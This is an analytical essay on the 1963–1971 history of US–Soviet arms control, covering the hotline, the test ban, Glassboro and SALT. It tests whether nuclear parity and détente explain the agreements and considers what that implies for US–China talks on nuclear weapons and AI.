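# Nuclear parity and détente in the US–Soviet agreements of 1971–1973, and whether such conditions exist between the United States and China in AI

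## What was signed in 1971–1973, and what parity and détente mean

Between September 1971 and June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union signed seven agreements on nuclear weapons, naval conduct and their relations with each other. Some limited the two countries' missiles and missile defences. Others set rules for how each government should act, or warn the other, when an accident or crisis might lead to war. Historians and diplomats often explain these agreements by strategic parity, meaning that the two nuclear arsenals had become roughly equal, and détente, meaning that political relations had eased. If such agreements require parity and détente, then rivals that lack them, as the United States and China may today, are unlikely to reach any on nuclear weapons or on artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States is ahead and China is determined to catch up.

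### The seven agreements

Four of the seven agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two governments began in November 1969. The navies negotiated one, and the other two were political declarations.

- 30 September 1971, the accident agreement: each side undertook to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to nuclear war.
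- 30 September 1971, the hotline agreement: the two governments added two satellite circuits to the emergency link that had joined Washington and Moscow since 1963.
- 25 May 1972, the Incidents at Sea agreement: the two navies adopted rules for avoiding collisions and for keeping out of each other's formations.
- 26 May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: each side gave up a nationwide defence against incoming missiles and kept the right to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece.
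- 26 May 1972, the Interim Agreement: for five years each side froze its launchers for land-based and submarine-based long-range missiles.
- 29 May 1972, the Basic Principles of Relations: the two governments promised restraint, and promised to settle their differences by peaceful means.
- 22 June 1973, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War: they promised to consult urgently whenever a risk of nuclear war arose.

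The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement were arms limitation agreements, meaning agreements that cap, ban or reduce weapons or capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, they were the first to restrain some of the two countries' central armaments. The ceilings on missile launchers were unequal. The United States was allowed 1,054 silos and 710 submarine launch tubes, while the Soviet Union was allowed 1,618 silos and 950 tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

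The remaining five are risk-reduction agreements, which deal with conduct, warning or communication and do not limit either side's weapons. Under the accident agreement, for example, each government had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of war, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971). Urgent messages were to go over the hotline. None of the nine articles caps a weapon, and the agreement has no end date. The rules for ships likewise did not limit the size of either fleet. As FAS recounts, they responded to a run of incidents in the late 1960s in which ships bumped one another and aircraft made threatening passes.

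This difference matters for the parity explanation. An arms limitation writes a ratio of forces into a treaty, so the two sides bargain over the existing ratio, while a rule about collisions or false alarms leaves that ratio unchanged. Even before looking at any case, there is reason to expect that inequality would obstruct arms limits more than such rules.

### Three senses of parity

In accounts of these years, "parity" can mean equal numbers, an equal ability to retaliate, or equal political standing. Whether the numbers were equal depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. A launcher is a silo, a submarine tube or a bomber. A warhead is one nuclear weapon, and a single missile may carry several. The table gives both counts for long-range forces at the end of each year. The figures come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, which Norris, Arkin and Cochran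 compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaigning and research organisation.

| End of year | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,653 | 235 | 3,267 | 481 |
| 1967 | 2,268 | 947 | 4,892 | 1,349 |
| 1969 | 2,109 | 1,431 | 4,736 | 1,815 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 2,207 | 7,601 | 2,573 |

The Soviet Union had one launcher for every seven American launchers in 1962 and a few more than the United States in 1972, the year of the missile agreements. But the American lead in warheads grew over that decade from about 2,800 to about 5,000, and in 1972 the United States still had nearly three times as many as the Soviet Union. It kept this lead because of MIRV, a technology that puts several warheads on one missile and sends each to a different target. American submarines had 656 launch tubes in both 1970 and 1972, but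 the number of warheads in them rose from 656 to 2,384.

All the Soviet figures are estimates, since Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, and the American ones vary with the counting rule. The Pentagon's public totals for mid-1972, which Norris and colleagues reprint, are lower for both countries, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads. The gap is smaller on that count, partly because the Pentagon assumed fewer bombs per bomber, but the American total is still more than twice the Soviet one. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, later revised the Soviet warhead total for 1972 only from 2,573 to 2,550. For launchers, the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* gives an official estimate of 1,527 land-based missile launchers, 516 submarine launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers on 1 October 1972. The total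 of 2,238 is within two per cent of the table's figure.

Equal ability to retaliate depends on how much of each force would survive an attack and what the surviving weapons could do, not just on the number of weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history *SALT II* defines strategic parity in these terms, as a situation in which each superpower could absorb a devastating first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. This situation is also called mutual vulnerability, and it can exist between forces of very different size. The same history attributes the Nixon administration's decision to join SALT to the arrival of parity in this sense. When the talks opened in November 1969, the United States still had nearly 50 percent more launchers than the Soviet Union and more than twice as many warheads.

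A few pages away, though, the U.S. Department of Defense history also says that the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity by May 1972. This seems to refer to relative size, and it dates the change up to two and a half years later. Such shifts in the meaning of "parity" are common, and they make the explanation hard to state precisely, because almost any date between the late 1960s and 1972 can count as the arrival of parity under some definition.

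US officials also disagreed about how secure their ability to retaliate was. The Pentagon worried that large, accurate Soviet missiles carrying MIRVs would one day destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. Analysts on the National Security Council staff replied that American submarines could still strike back. *Arms Control in the Cold War*, a 2009 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, describes mutual vulnerability as an existing fact that the ABM Treaty put in writing, and adds that the Soviets never fully accepted the American doctrine based on that vulnerability.

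Equal political standing means that each government treats the other as a power of the same rank, with interests of the same weight. The evidence for it is in the wording of the documents. In the Basic Principles, the two governments based their relations on recognising each other's security interests according to the "principle of equality", and declared attempts to gain unilateral advantage inconsistent with that aim. A year later, in principles for further SALT negotiations, they recognised each other's "equal security interests". The unequal ceilings of the Interim Agreement were also partly a matter of political standing. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, the higher Soviet numbers mattered more for political perceptions than for military reasons. Although the agreement left the United States with three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, an American senator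 could see inferiority in a limit of 1,054 silos against the Soviet Union's 1,618.

### What détente was

Détente was the easing of US–Soviet relations from about 1969 to the late 1970s, which both governments pursued as policy. Their rivalry continued, and they described détente differently. The Soviet government preferred the phrase "peaceful coexistence". In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on America, took the Basic Principles as proof that the United States had accepted peaceful coexistence as the only realistic basis for relations in the nuclear age and had signed a contract to that effect.

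Arbatov's reading shows why détente is hard to use as an explanation for the agreements. If the agreements are themselves the evidence that relations had improved, then agreements and improved relations go together by definition, which explains nothing. The documents also built on one another. The preamble of the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war, which FAS reproduces, cites the 1972 Basic Principles. Testing whether détente made agreement possible requires judging relations by other evidence, such as wars in which the two sides backed opposite parties, trade, summits held or cancelled, and what leaders told their own officials.

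### The claim as applied to China

Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat who was acting head of the State Department's East Asia bureau until 2018, compared US–Soviet and US–China relations in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, in about 2021. American officials had been citing the Cold War agreements as a template for "guardrails" that would keep competition with China from turning into war. Chinese officials were unenthusiastic, and had stayed away from nuclear talks with the United States and Russia in Vienna and put off proposals for defence hotlines. Thornton argued that American officials were overlooking four conditions that had existed between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not exist between the United States and China.

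Thornton's essay lists détente first, as perhaps the most important condition. The American and Soviet governments signed while relations were improving, whereas China saw the United States as driving a deterioration. The second condition is rough balance, which for Thornton includes arsenals at parity, similar weapons and doctrines, and military encounters that took place all over the world. Most of the worrying encounters between American and Chinese forces, by contrast, happen close to China or to areas that China claims, so a rule on conduct during encounters would apply mostly to operations near China's coast. Beijing could object to that even if its arsenal matched the American one.

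The third condition is a shared wish to cut military spending. Thornton saw little appetite for cuts in Washington, and thought the Chinese government did not see itself as racing and regarded America's defence budget as a mistake it had no reason to correct. The Cold War record supports this condition only in part. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, SALT did not reduce defence spending, and both SALT agreements required a significant increase in the American defence budget. Missile defence supports the condition better. The American system was hugely expensive and did not work, the Senate was refusing to pay for it, and the Soviets were glad to end a costly technological race they expected to lose.

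The fourth is balanced transparency. Cold War negotiators assumed that both sides could reveal more about their forces without putting either at a disadvantage, though Thornton concedes that this proved difficult in practice. China's defence posture relies on keeping others uncertain about what it has and what it would do, especially over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders fear that greater certainty would encourage the United States to take more risks. This objection applies to risk reduction as well as to limits, because warnings and notifications also reveal information.

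Thornton concludes that the differences "augur poorly" for similar progress, but does not call agreement impossible. The essay also contains some evidence that agreement does not strictly require parity. During the Obama administration, the US and Chinese militaries made some progress on regular talks and on agreements to prevent incidents, although their countries' nuclear arsenals were far from equal. Thornton credits the pragmatic atmosphere of those years. If that is right, relations mattered more than the balance of forces.

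Other writers on China make a narrower argument, about arms limits alone. Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared about 3,800 active American warheads with perhaps fewer than 300 operational Chinese ones, and concluded that this asymmetry made an agreement limiting only nuclear weapons effectively impossible. That ratio, roughly thirteen to one, is larger than the one between Washington and Moscow in 1962, though the count differs somewhat from the table's. McKeon and Melamed, in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, likewise list China's smaller arsenal first among the reasons why bringing Beijing into traditional arms limits would probably be infeasible in the near term. Luxembourg Forum's *Lessons From the Cold War on Preventing a U.S.-China Arms Race* agrees that without parity China will not rush into talks on cutting arsenals, but says it should be possible to move faster with Beijing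 on other matters than Washington once did with Moscow.

All of this concerns military relations. Thornton writes of arsenals, ships, aircraft and telephone lines, and comes closest to AI in suggesting talks on "new and destabilizing technologies", with cyber warfare as the example. Applying the argument to AI requires finding an equivalent for each condition. A lead in AI is usually expressed as the number of months by which one country's best models trail the other's. It is unclear whether governments treat a lag of some months as they treated a ratio of warheads, and even less clear what would correspond to the ability to retaliate.

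### How to test it

There are good reasons to think parity might make agreement easier. A government that is level with its rival can accept a freeze without locking in a disadvantage. Equal forces also permit equal limits, which are easy to write and to defend at home. By contrast, FAS notes that the Interim Agreement required rather complex and precise provisions because American and Soviet forces were asymmetrical. Finally, if neither side expects to be stronger next year, neither gains by waiting. These reasons apply mainly to limits and much less to a hotline, which takes nothing from the side that is behind and gives the side that is ahead no reason to hold out for better terms.

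The claim that parity or détente helps bring about agreements is weaker than the claim that it is necessary for them. If it were necessary, no agreement of this kind could occur without it, and one clear exception would refute the claim. If it only helps, we should expect exceptions, and the evidence has to come from a pattern of agreements that arrive sooner or go further when the condition holds. If two governments had parity and good relations and still failed to agree, that would show that these conditions are not sufficient.

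An article in War on the Rocks, an American journal on security policy, rejects the strict view that arms control requires détente. It argues that states have signed arms control agreements in bad times as well as good. Its main example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides negotiated amid tense relations. The example only partly supports the argument, because Mikhail Gorbachev had by then come to power and begun to change Soviet policy towards the West. Relations can change during negotiations, so the date of signature alone is a poor guide to the relations that produced a treaty.

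Three questions therefore apply to every agreement and every refusal. The first is what the balance was in the matter being regulated. For a rule about ships, this means the two navies and where they sailed, and the number of warheads may be irrelevant. The second is how political relations stood, judged by evidence other than the agreement itself. The third is why each government signed or refused at that moment and not a few years earlier or later. This last question allows for causes that the standard explanation omits, such as a recent scare, a system that did not work, or a parliament unwilling to fund the system.

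## Agreement and refusal before parity, 1963–1968

At the beginning of 1963, the American long-range arsenal was still several times the size of the Soviet one. By August, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a treaty restricting nuclear tests. Over the next four years the Soviet force grew quickly, but Moscow rejected or put off each American proposal to limit missiles. It accepted talks in mid-1968, but Washington shelved them because Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. Agreement was no easier in 1967 than in 1963, although the two forces were closer to equal, so growing equality alone does not seem to have made agreement easier.

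### The missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After almost two weeks in which either side might have started a war, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Letters between the two men took hours to transmit and translate.

The hotline dealt with that problem directly. According to an internal history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency compiled from 1968 onwards, Washington proposed it in 1962 as one of several measures against war by accident or miscalculation. The others were advance notice of major military movements, observation posts and an exchange of military missions. In the spring of 1963 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate about the hotline but not the other measures, and the two sides concluded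 the agreement on 20 June.

The test ban is better evidence of the crisis's effect, because the Soviet government rejected one version before the crisis and accepted much the same version after it. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two treaties, and it rejected both. The first would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with no international inspection. The second would have banned all tests but required inspectors, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

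After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union began to make concessions. It suggested automatic seismic stations in the nuclear powers' territory, and then Khrushchev offered two or three on-site inspections a year. The Americans and British asked for seven stations and seven inspections, but the Soviets would not accept more than three of either. Khrushchev then dropped the offer of inspections and accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. The ratio of forces cannot have changed enough in eleven months to explain the reversal.

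In *What History Can Teach*, James Cameron (2020) attributes agreement before parity to the crisis and the German question. Germany had no peace treaty to settle its division, and West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that the Western powers leave the city. Cameron follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in interpreting these ultimatums as a sign that the Soviets feared West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and then try to overturn the division. In mid-1961 Kennedy considered a trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons, but his administration was unwilling to force this on an ally.

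The failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer useful, and the test ban allowed an indirect version of the same trade. A ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for a country to develop its first nuclear weapons. While negotiating the treaty, American and Soviet officials came to an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to seek a bomb if the Soviets left West Berlin alone, and that it could best protect West Berlin by not acquiring one. The United States also promised to keep a sizeable force in West Germany more or less permanently.

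On this account, the treaty resulted more from a political settlement than from the state of the two arsenals. It therefore does not show that rivals can agree while their relations stay bad. US–Soviet relations were very bad during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 but noticeably better by the following summer, and the crisis seems to have caused much of the improvement. Some advocates of an AI agreement hope that a crisis would have a similar effect.

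The gap in numbers also mattered less to Kennedy because briefings on American war plans had shown him, Cameron reports, that even a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. He therefore already saw the two countries as mutually vulnerable when the Soviet Union had only a fraction of the American arsenal. Khrushchev said at the Moscow negotiations that his country had quite enough missiles, though the build-up that followed suggests that his government did not stay content for long. The events of 1963 suggest that agreement does not require equal numbers, though it may still require an ability to retaliate.

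American officials still cited their country's superiority to win over sceptics. Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in November 1962 that superior forces had prevailed in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued to the Senate that the test ban treaty could widen the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. He privately assured Adenauer that only the West's growing military power had made the ban possible. Because these statements were meant to persuade sceptics, they are weak evidence of why Moscow signed. But they show how inequality can help the stronger side ratify an agreement, if its legislators believe the agreement preserves their country's lead.

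### What Moscow refused in the same years

One objection to using 1963 as a test is that both agreements were easy to reach because they limited little. The hotline limited nothing. The test ban did not cap weapons, and both countries kept testing them underground.

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of American and Soviet strategic missiles, bombers and defences. The Soviets complained that the freeze required too much inspection and would leave room for a planned NATO fleet of missile ships with multinational crews. Their ambassador hinted that something might be possible without inspectors, but he made no counter-offer. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority.

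A proposal to stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons failed for a similar reason. Moscow said it might reveal the size of the Soviet stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer favour the United States. In 1964 the two governments and Britain did announce cuts in production, each on its own authority and without inspection. The agency's historians doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

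While the nuclear balance stayed the same and relations remained fairly good, Moscow accepted agreements that did not affect its nuclear inferiority but refused those that would have required it to stay inferior. This is what one would expect if parity matters for arms limitation but not for risk reduction.

Even so, the two sides did not always agree easily on measures that limited nothing. One American proposal was for observation posts, where foreign officers at airfields, ports or railway junctions could warn of preparations for a surprise attack. Khrushchev had said before the 1963 negotiations that he favoured such posts. But the Soviet negotiators would discuss them only together with removing nuclear weapons from Germany and reducing foreign troops in central Europe, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko was still insisting on this at the end of 1964. The German question, which had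 helped to bring about the test ban, blocked the posts even though they would not have required either side to give up any missiles. Moscow had also rejected the three-environment test ban in August 1962, although that ban would have limited just as little.

### Glassboro

McNamara announced in November 1966 that the Soviet Union was starting to deploy anti-ballistic missiles. American officials feared that each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles to overwhelm them. In January 1967 Johnson wrote to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier since Khrushchev's fall in 1964, to propose talks on a "stable balance of forces". The Soviet government had already said that it would consider limits on defences only alongside limits on offensive missiles. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, accepted this condition in writing when he delivered the letter.

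Kosygin replied in February that he was willing to exchange views. But Gromyko gave Thompson a statement accusing the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. Gromyko wanted both sides to cut their missiles to strictly limited numbers, which would have removed the American lead.

The suspicion was well founded. On 14 March Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the arms control agency, told the president's senior advisers that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles, although the Soviets would be ahead in shorter-range missiles and in defences. At the same meeting General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to maintain American superiority, while McNamara doubted that anyone could meaningfully define it. A few days later Washington instructed Thompson to tell the Soviets that it did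 not want to freeze an advantage for either side. Thompson repeated this in an August letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, which the National Security Archive has published. American officials may have sincerely wanted stability, but a freeze would also have preserved their lead in intercontinental missiles.

Johnson and Kosygin met at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967, while Kosygin was in the country for a United Nations session on that month's Arab–Israeli war. Johnson pressed from the first morning for an announcement that talks would begin. According to a later summary by Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble. At lunch McNamara explained the case for limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans were willing to consider the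 whole arms race, and McNamara repeated that they were. In the afternoon Kosygin was still complaining about a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones.

Two days later Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin again objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and Johnson again corrected him. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin then offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts, but saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

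Kosygin disagreed with the American argument for limiting defences, though some accounts say that Soviet leaders failed to understand it. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes them as baffled by the idea that limiting defences could be good, since nuclear doctrine belonged to the military and the party leadership had probably never heard the matter discussed in detail. But Kosygin had discussed it at length with British ministers in London four months earlier. According to the notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he said he fully understood how one side's defences stimulate the other side's offensive weapons. He thought it obscene to prefer "killing people in the cheapest possible way", and he predicted that money saved on defences would go into offensive missiles. He also called missile defence very costly and said that Moscow had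 not taken a final decision. Part of his objection was reasonable, because the United States was ahead in the missiles that the money would buy.

The Soviet government was also divided. Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, told Thompson after Glassboro that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone rather than in front of a table full of officials.

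Vietnam was a real obstacle to US–Soviet agreement, but it did not block every treaty. After Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, Moscow put relations into what American diplomats called a "freeze." The two governments still signed the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and kept working on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The US embassy in Moscow thought the Soviets made exceptions for whatever they considered overwhelmingly in their interest, according to the State Department's summary of its documentary volume on the Soviet Union for these years. Foy Kohler, Thompson's predecessor in Moscow, believed the Soviets had pursued the space treaty because they could not afford an arms race in space.

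If Vietnam did not prevent those treaties, it can only partly explain the Soviet refusal to set a date for missile talks. Missile limits differed from the treaties because they would have applied to a Soviet force that was growing rapidly and, at the end of 1967, had fewer than half as many launchers as the American force. This fits the claim that a country that is catching up resists limits, but it fits much less well with the idea that mutual vulnerability is enough for an agreement. In September 1967 McNamara said publicly that the United States had no first-strike capability and that the Soviets could inflict unacceptable damage. In the same speech he still claimed superiority, although the arms control agency had tried to have that claim removed, and he announced a light missile defence directed mainly at China.

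### Acceptance and invasion in 1968

Johnson wrote to Kosygin again in January 1968 and got no immediate answer. On 2 May he proposed announcing talks during the United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kosygin replied on 21 June that he attached great importance to restraint in the arms race, and on 27 June he agreed to an announcement, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records. Johnson announced the talks on 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature.

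American commentators immediately explained the decision by parity. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, an ABC broadcast of the same day, argued that Soviet leaders would never have approved talks unless they judged themselves equal to the United States. The broadcast inferred this from the decision itself, so the claim is not evidence of why they took it. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok for a similar but more careful explanation, that Moscow wanted to turn its growing power into diplomatic standing. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) instead emphasises the Soviet wish to avoid a missile defence race that would worsen the race in offensive missiles. By then the United States had its own missile defence programme, which Moscow could bargain over.

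The timing supports some version of the parity argument, since the Soviet force was much closer to the American one than it had been in 1964. But it still trailed in launchers, and by more in warheads. Agreeing to talk also committed Moscow to very little, because it could keep building missiles during negotiations.

The American position for the talks suggests that a quick agreement was unlikely in any case. On 14 August the president's advisers approved a proposal to freeze land-based missile launchers and missile submarines and to allow each side the same number of missile-defence launchers. It left out bombers, of which the United States had many more, and MIRVs, which it was about to test. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, had warned in April that the Soviets would think an earlier, simpler version heavily favoured America. The Joint Chiefs' first criterion for any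 agreement was to maintain overall American superiority in numbers.

Meanwhile, on about 18 August, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, approved Kosygin's letter to Johnson, which proposed that delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September and that the two sides announce this on 22 August. On 19 August the Soviets invited Johnson to Leningrad for a summit in early October. The White House planned to announce the summit on the morning of 21 August.

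On the evening of 20 August, Dobrynin came to the White House and read Johnson a message about Czechoslovakia, where a reformist communist government had been loosening the party's control. According to the message, the Soviet Union and its allies were sending in troops at the Czechoslovak government's request. Johnson said he would study it with Rusk in the morning and, according to a record the CIA has released, admitted he had missed a word or two. The White House put off its announcement.

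The Politburo evidently saw no contradiction between the invasion and the talks, since it was arranging both in the same days. Washington now practised linkage, making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another, as Kosygin had done at Glassboro with Vietnam and the Middle East. In both cases, bad relations rather than the state of the two arsenals determined the answer the other side received. This was clearer in 1968 than in 1967, because by August 1968 both governments had already agreed to negotiate.

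Johnson did not want to give up. In September his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Dobrynin a list of principles for the talks. The Soviets accepted them and asked to add that neither side should gain a military advantage and that both should have "equal security". They also suggested studying ways to prevent accidental situations that might lead to the use of strategic weapons, a subject the two governments took up separately in 1971. The Pentagon wanted to strike out "equal" in case it implied equal numbers, so American officials settled on a promise that security would be "assured equally for both sides".

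Others in Washington thought that any summit would seem to condone the invasion. Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, made this argument to Rusk and added that a summit would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO. Fisher argued in October for starting talks immediately, since a new administration would need months to prepare and by then MIRV tests might have made success impossible. Rusk declined to pass Fisher's advice on to the president.

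Richard Nixon won the presidential election in November and let Moscow know that he seriously objected to a summit before he took office. By 11 December the White House had become less interested in one. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as defence secretary, had warned that a Nixon team might need a year to get ready, and he was nearly right. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger at first hoped to use the prospect of talks to get Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam, and they wanted Congress to fund missile defence as a bargaining chip. SALT opened almost fourteen months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion had stopped the talks from starting on time, but the change of president accounts for most of the wait that followed.

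## The 1971 accident and hotline agreements

SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, and later sessions alternated between Vienna and Helsinki. The two governments signed the accident and hotline agreements on 30 September 1971, almost two years into the talks. They did not agree on any limit on missiles for another eight months. By 1971 both governments wanted better relations, mostly for reasons that had little to do with accidental war. Nuclear parity accounts for only some of those reasons.

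### Why Moscow wanted détente

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese border troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. Fighting broke out again in August on the Central Asian part of the border. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union now had a hostile nuclear neighbour in the east as well as NATO in the west, so it had good reason to improve relations with one of them. It also had reason to fear that Washington and Beijing would join forces against it.

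*U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, an essay in the online magazine ChinaFile, adds two economic motives: the cost of the arms build-up and the hope that trade with the West would ease Soviet economic problems. For the first, it quotes the Soviet party leader Leonid Brezhnev, who told President Gerald Ford in 1974 that the billions going into nuclear weapons would be "much better spent for the benefit of the people". Brezhnev said this during an arms negotiation three years after the accident agreement, so it is weak evidence of Soviet thinking in 1970, when the Soviet Union was still starting work on new groups of missile silos.

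Nixon came to a similar view of Soviet motives. He thought the Soviet military was resisting arms control, while civilian leaders saw a need for détente because of economic difficulties and China. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, found this in the recordings Nixon secretly made in the White House from February 1971. Nixon was guessing about a closed government, though his guess fits Soviet actions elsewhere.

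The Soviet government also wanted the West to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe, including the division of Germany. On 20 July 1970 Ambassador Dobrynin read Kissinger a note on this, which the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*. According to the note, Nixon had affirmed an American interest in keeping the territorial status quo in Europe and had recognised special Soviet interests in Eastern Europe. This assurance was valuable because Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia less than two years earlier. The Soviets also used the note to request an all-European security conference. To get one, Moscow and its allies offered to discuss reducing foreign troops in Europe and to put the environment on the agenda, two subjects that interested the Americans.

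Moscow wanted recognition as an equal in the weapons talks too. Shortly before meeting Kissinger on 7 July 1970, Dobrynin sent him a written statement of the Soviet position. In it the Soviet government called "equal security" an indispensable condition for limiting strategic arms. It complained that the American proposals left out aircraft carriers and forward-based aircraft and missiles that could strike Soviet territory, and it wanted compensation if they stayed. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, so by its reckoning equal numbers of long-range launchers would still have left it at a disadvantage.

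### Why Washington wanted it

Vietnam dominated Nixon's foreign policy in early 1971. South Vietnamese troops were fighting in Laos with American air support, and opponents of the war were planning large protests for the spring. Nixon hoped that a breakthrough in SALT would make North Vietnam negotiate seriously. Kissinger reasoned that Hanoi could never be sure what Moscow had privately arranged with Washington, whatever the Soviets told it. Nixon also expected a difficult re-election campaign and wanted voters to see him as a statesman committed to peace.

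The war had turned much of Congress against military spending, which threatened Safeguard, the American missile defence programme and Nixon's main bargaining chip in SALT. The Pentagon planned up to twelve Safeguard sites, while the Soviet Union had only a limited system around Moscow. But in August 1969 the Senate had split evenly on a motion to stop the programme, and opposition continued. Early in 1971 Nixon told leading senators of both parties that progress in the talks was at least modestly encouraging, and asked them not to undercut him by opposing Safeguard. Although the United States had the better technology, Nixon had reason to hurry, because Congress might take away that advantage before he could trade it for an agreement.

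West Germany gave Washington another reason for détente. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in October 1969, was pursuing his own opening to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. According to Cameron, American officials feared that this foreshadowed a greater shift towards independence than it really did. Cameron also suggests that parity may have encouraged détente indirectly. As Europeans came to believe that Washington and Moscow had reached an approximate "balance of terror" (closer to mutual vulnerability than to equal numbers of weapons), they worried less about a war between the two and felt freer to set their own policies. American and Soviet leaders then had a common interest in keeping their allies in line.

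Nixon and Kissinger did not openly oppose Brandt, but they wanted to influence how fast relations in Europe improved. In July 1970 Kissinger told Dobrynin that Washington had done nothing to discourage West Germany's coming negotiations with Moscow on renouncing force. By the spring of 1971 Kissinger was prepared to delay the four-power talks on Berlin's status to get Soviet concessions on missiles, even though, as Garrity and Mahan point out, the delay might have brought down Brandt's government.

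The opening to China gave Washington more leverage over Moscow. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and on 15 July Nixon announced he would go there himself. Kissinger had told Nixon that spring that they could "whipsaw the two of them", meaning China and the Soviet Union. He thought the threat of an alliance with Beijing would be enough to bring the Soviets back to serious diplomacy. The accident agreement followed eleven weeks after Nixon's announcement, and on 12 October Washington and Moscow announced a summit of their own. The State Department Office of the Historian's document collection, *Soviet Union, October 1970–October 1971*, covers these months in a chapter called "Between Beijing and Moscow".

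The delegations had resolved the main issues in both texts by the summer of 1971, after more than a year of discussion. The China announcement may have made Moscow keener to sign, but it cannot explain why the two sides had negotiated the texts.

### A Soviet proposal about third countries

In September 1968, the Soviet government suggested studying accidental war. Once SALT began, both delegations discussed the subject in parallel with the main negotiations. According to the U.S. Department of State, these early sessions showed that the concern was mutual. The delegations later set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline.

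In Vienna in 1970, the Soviets wanted the agreement to cover "provocative" attacks as well as accidental ones, meaning attacks by a third country that might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war with each other. In early July Vladimir Semyonov, the head of the Soviet delegation, handed his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, a note on the subject at a concert. Kissinger told Dobrynin on 9 July that it seemed almost to suggest a US–Soviet alliance against any country that committed such a provocation.

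Washington could see that the note was aimed at China, even though it did not name China. Apart from the two superpowers and China, the only nuclear powers were Britain and France, both American allies, and the Soviet Union had recently fought China on their common border. Dobrynin had also earlier asked an American official whether the problem of Communist China would affect the American position in SALT. Nixon had already noticed the connection in June, when Kissinger reported to him that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defences to protection against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

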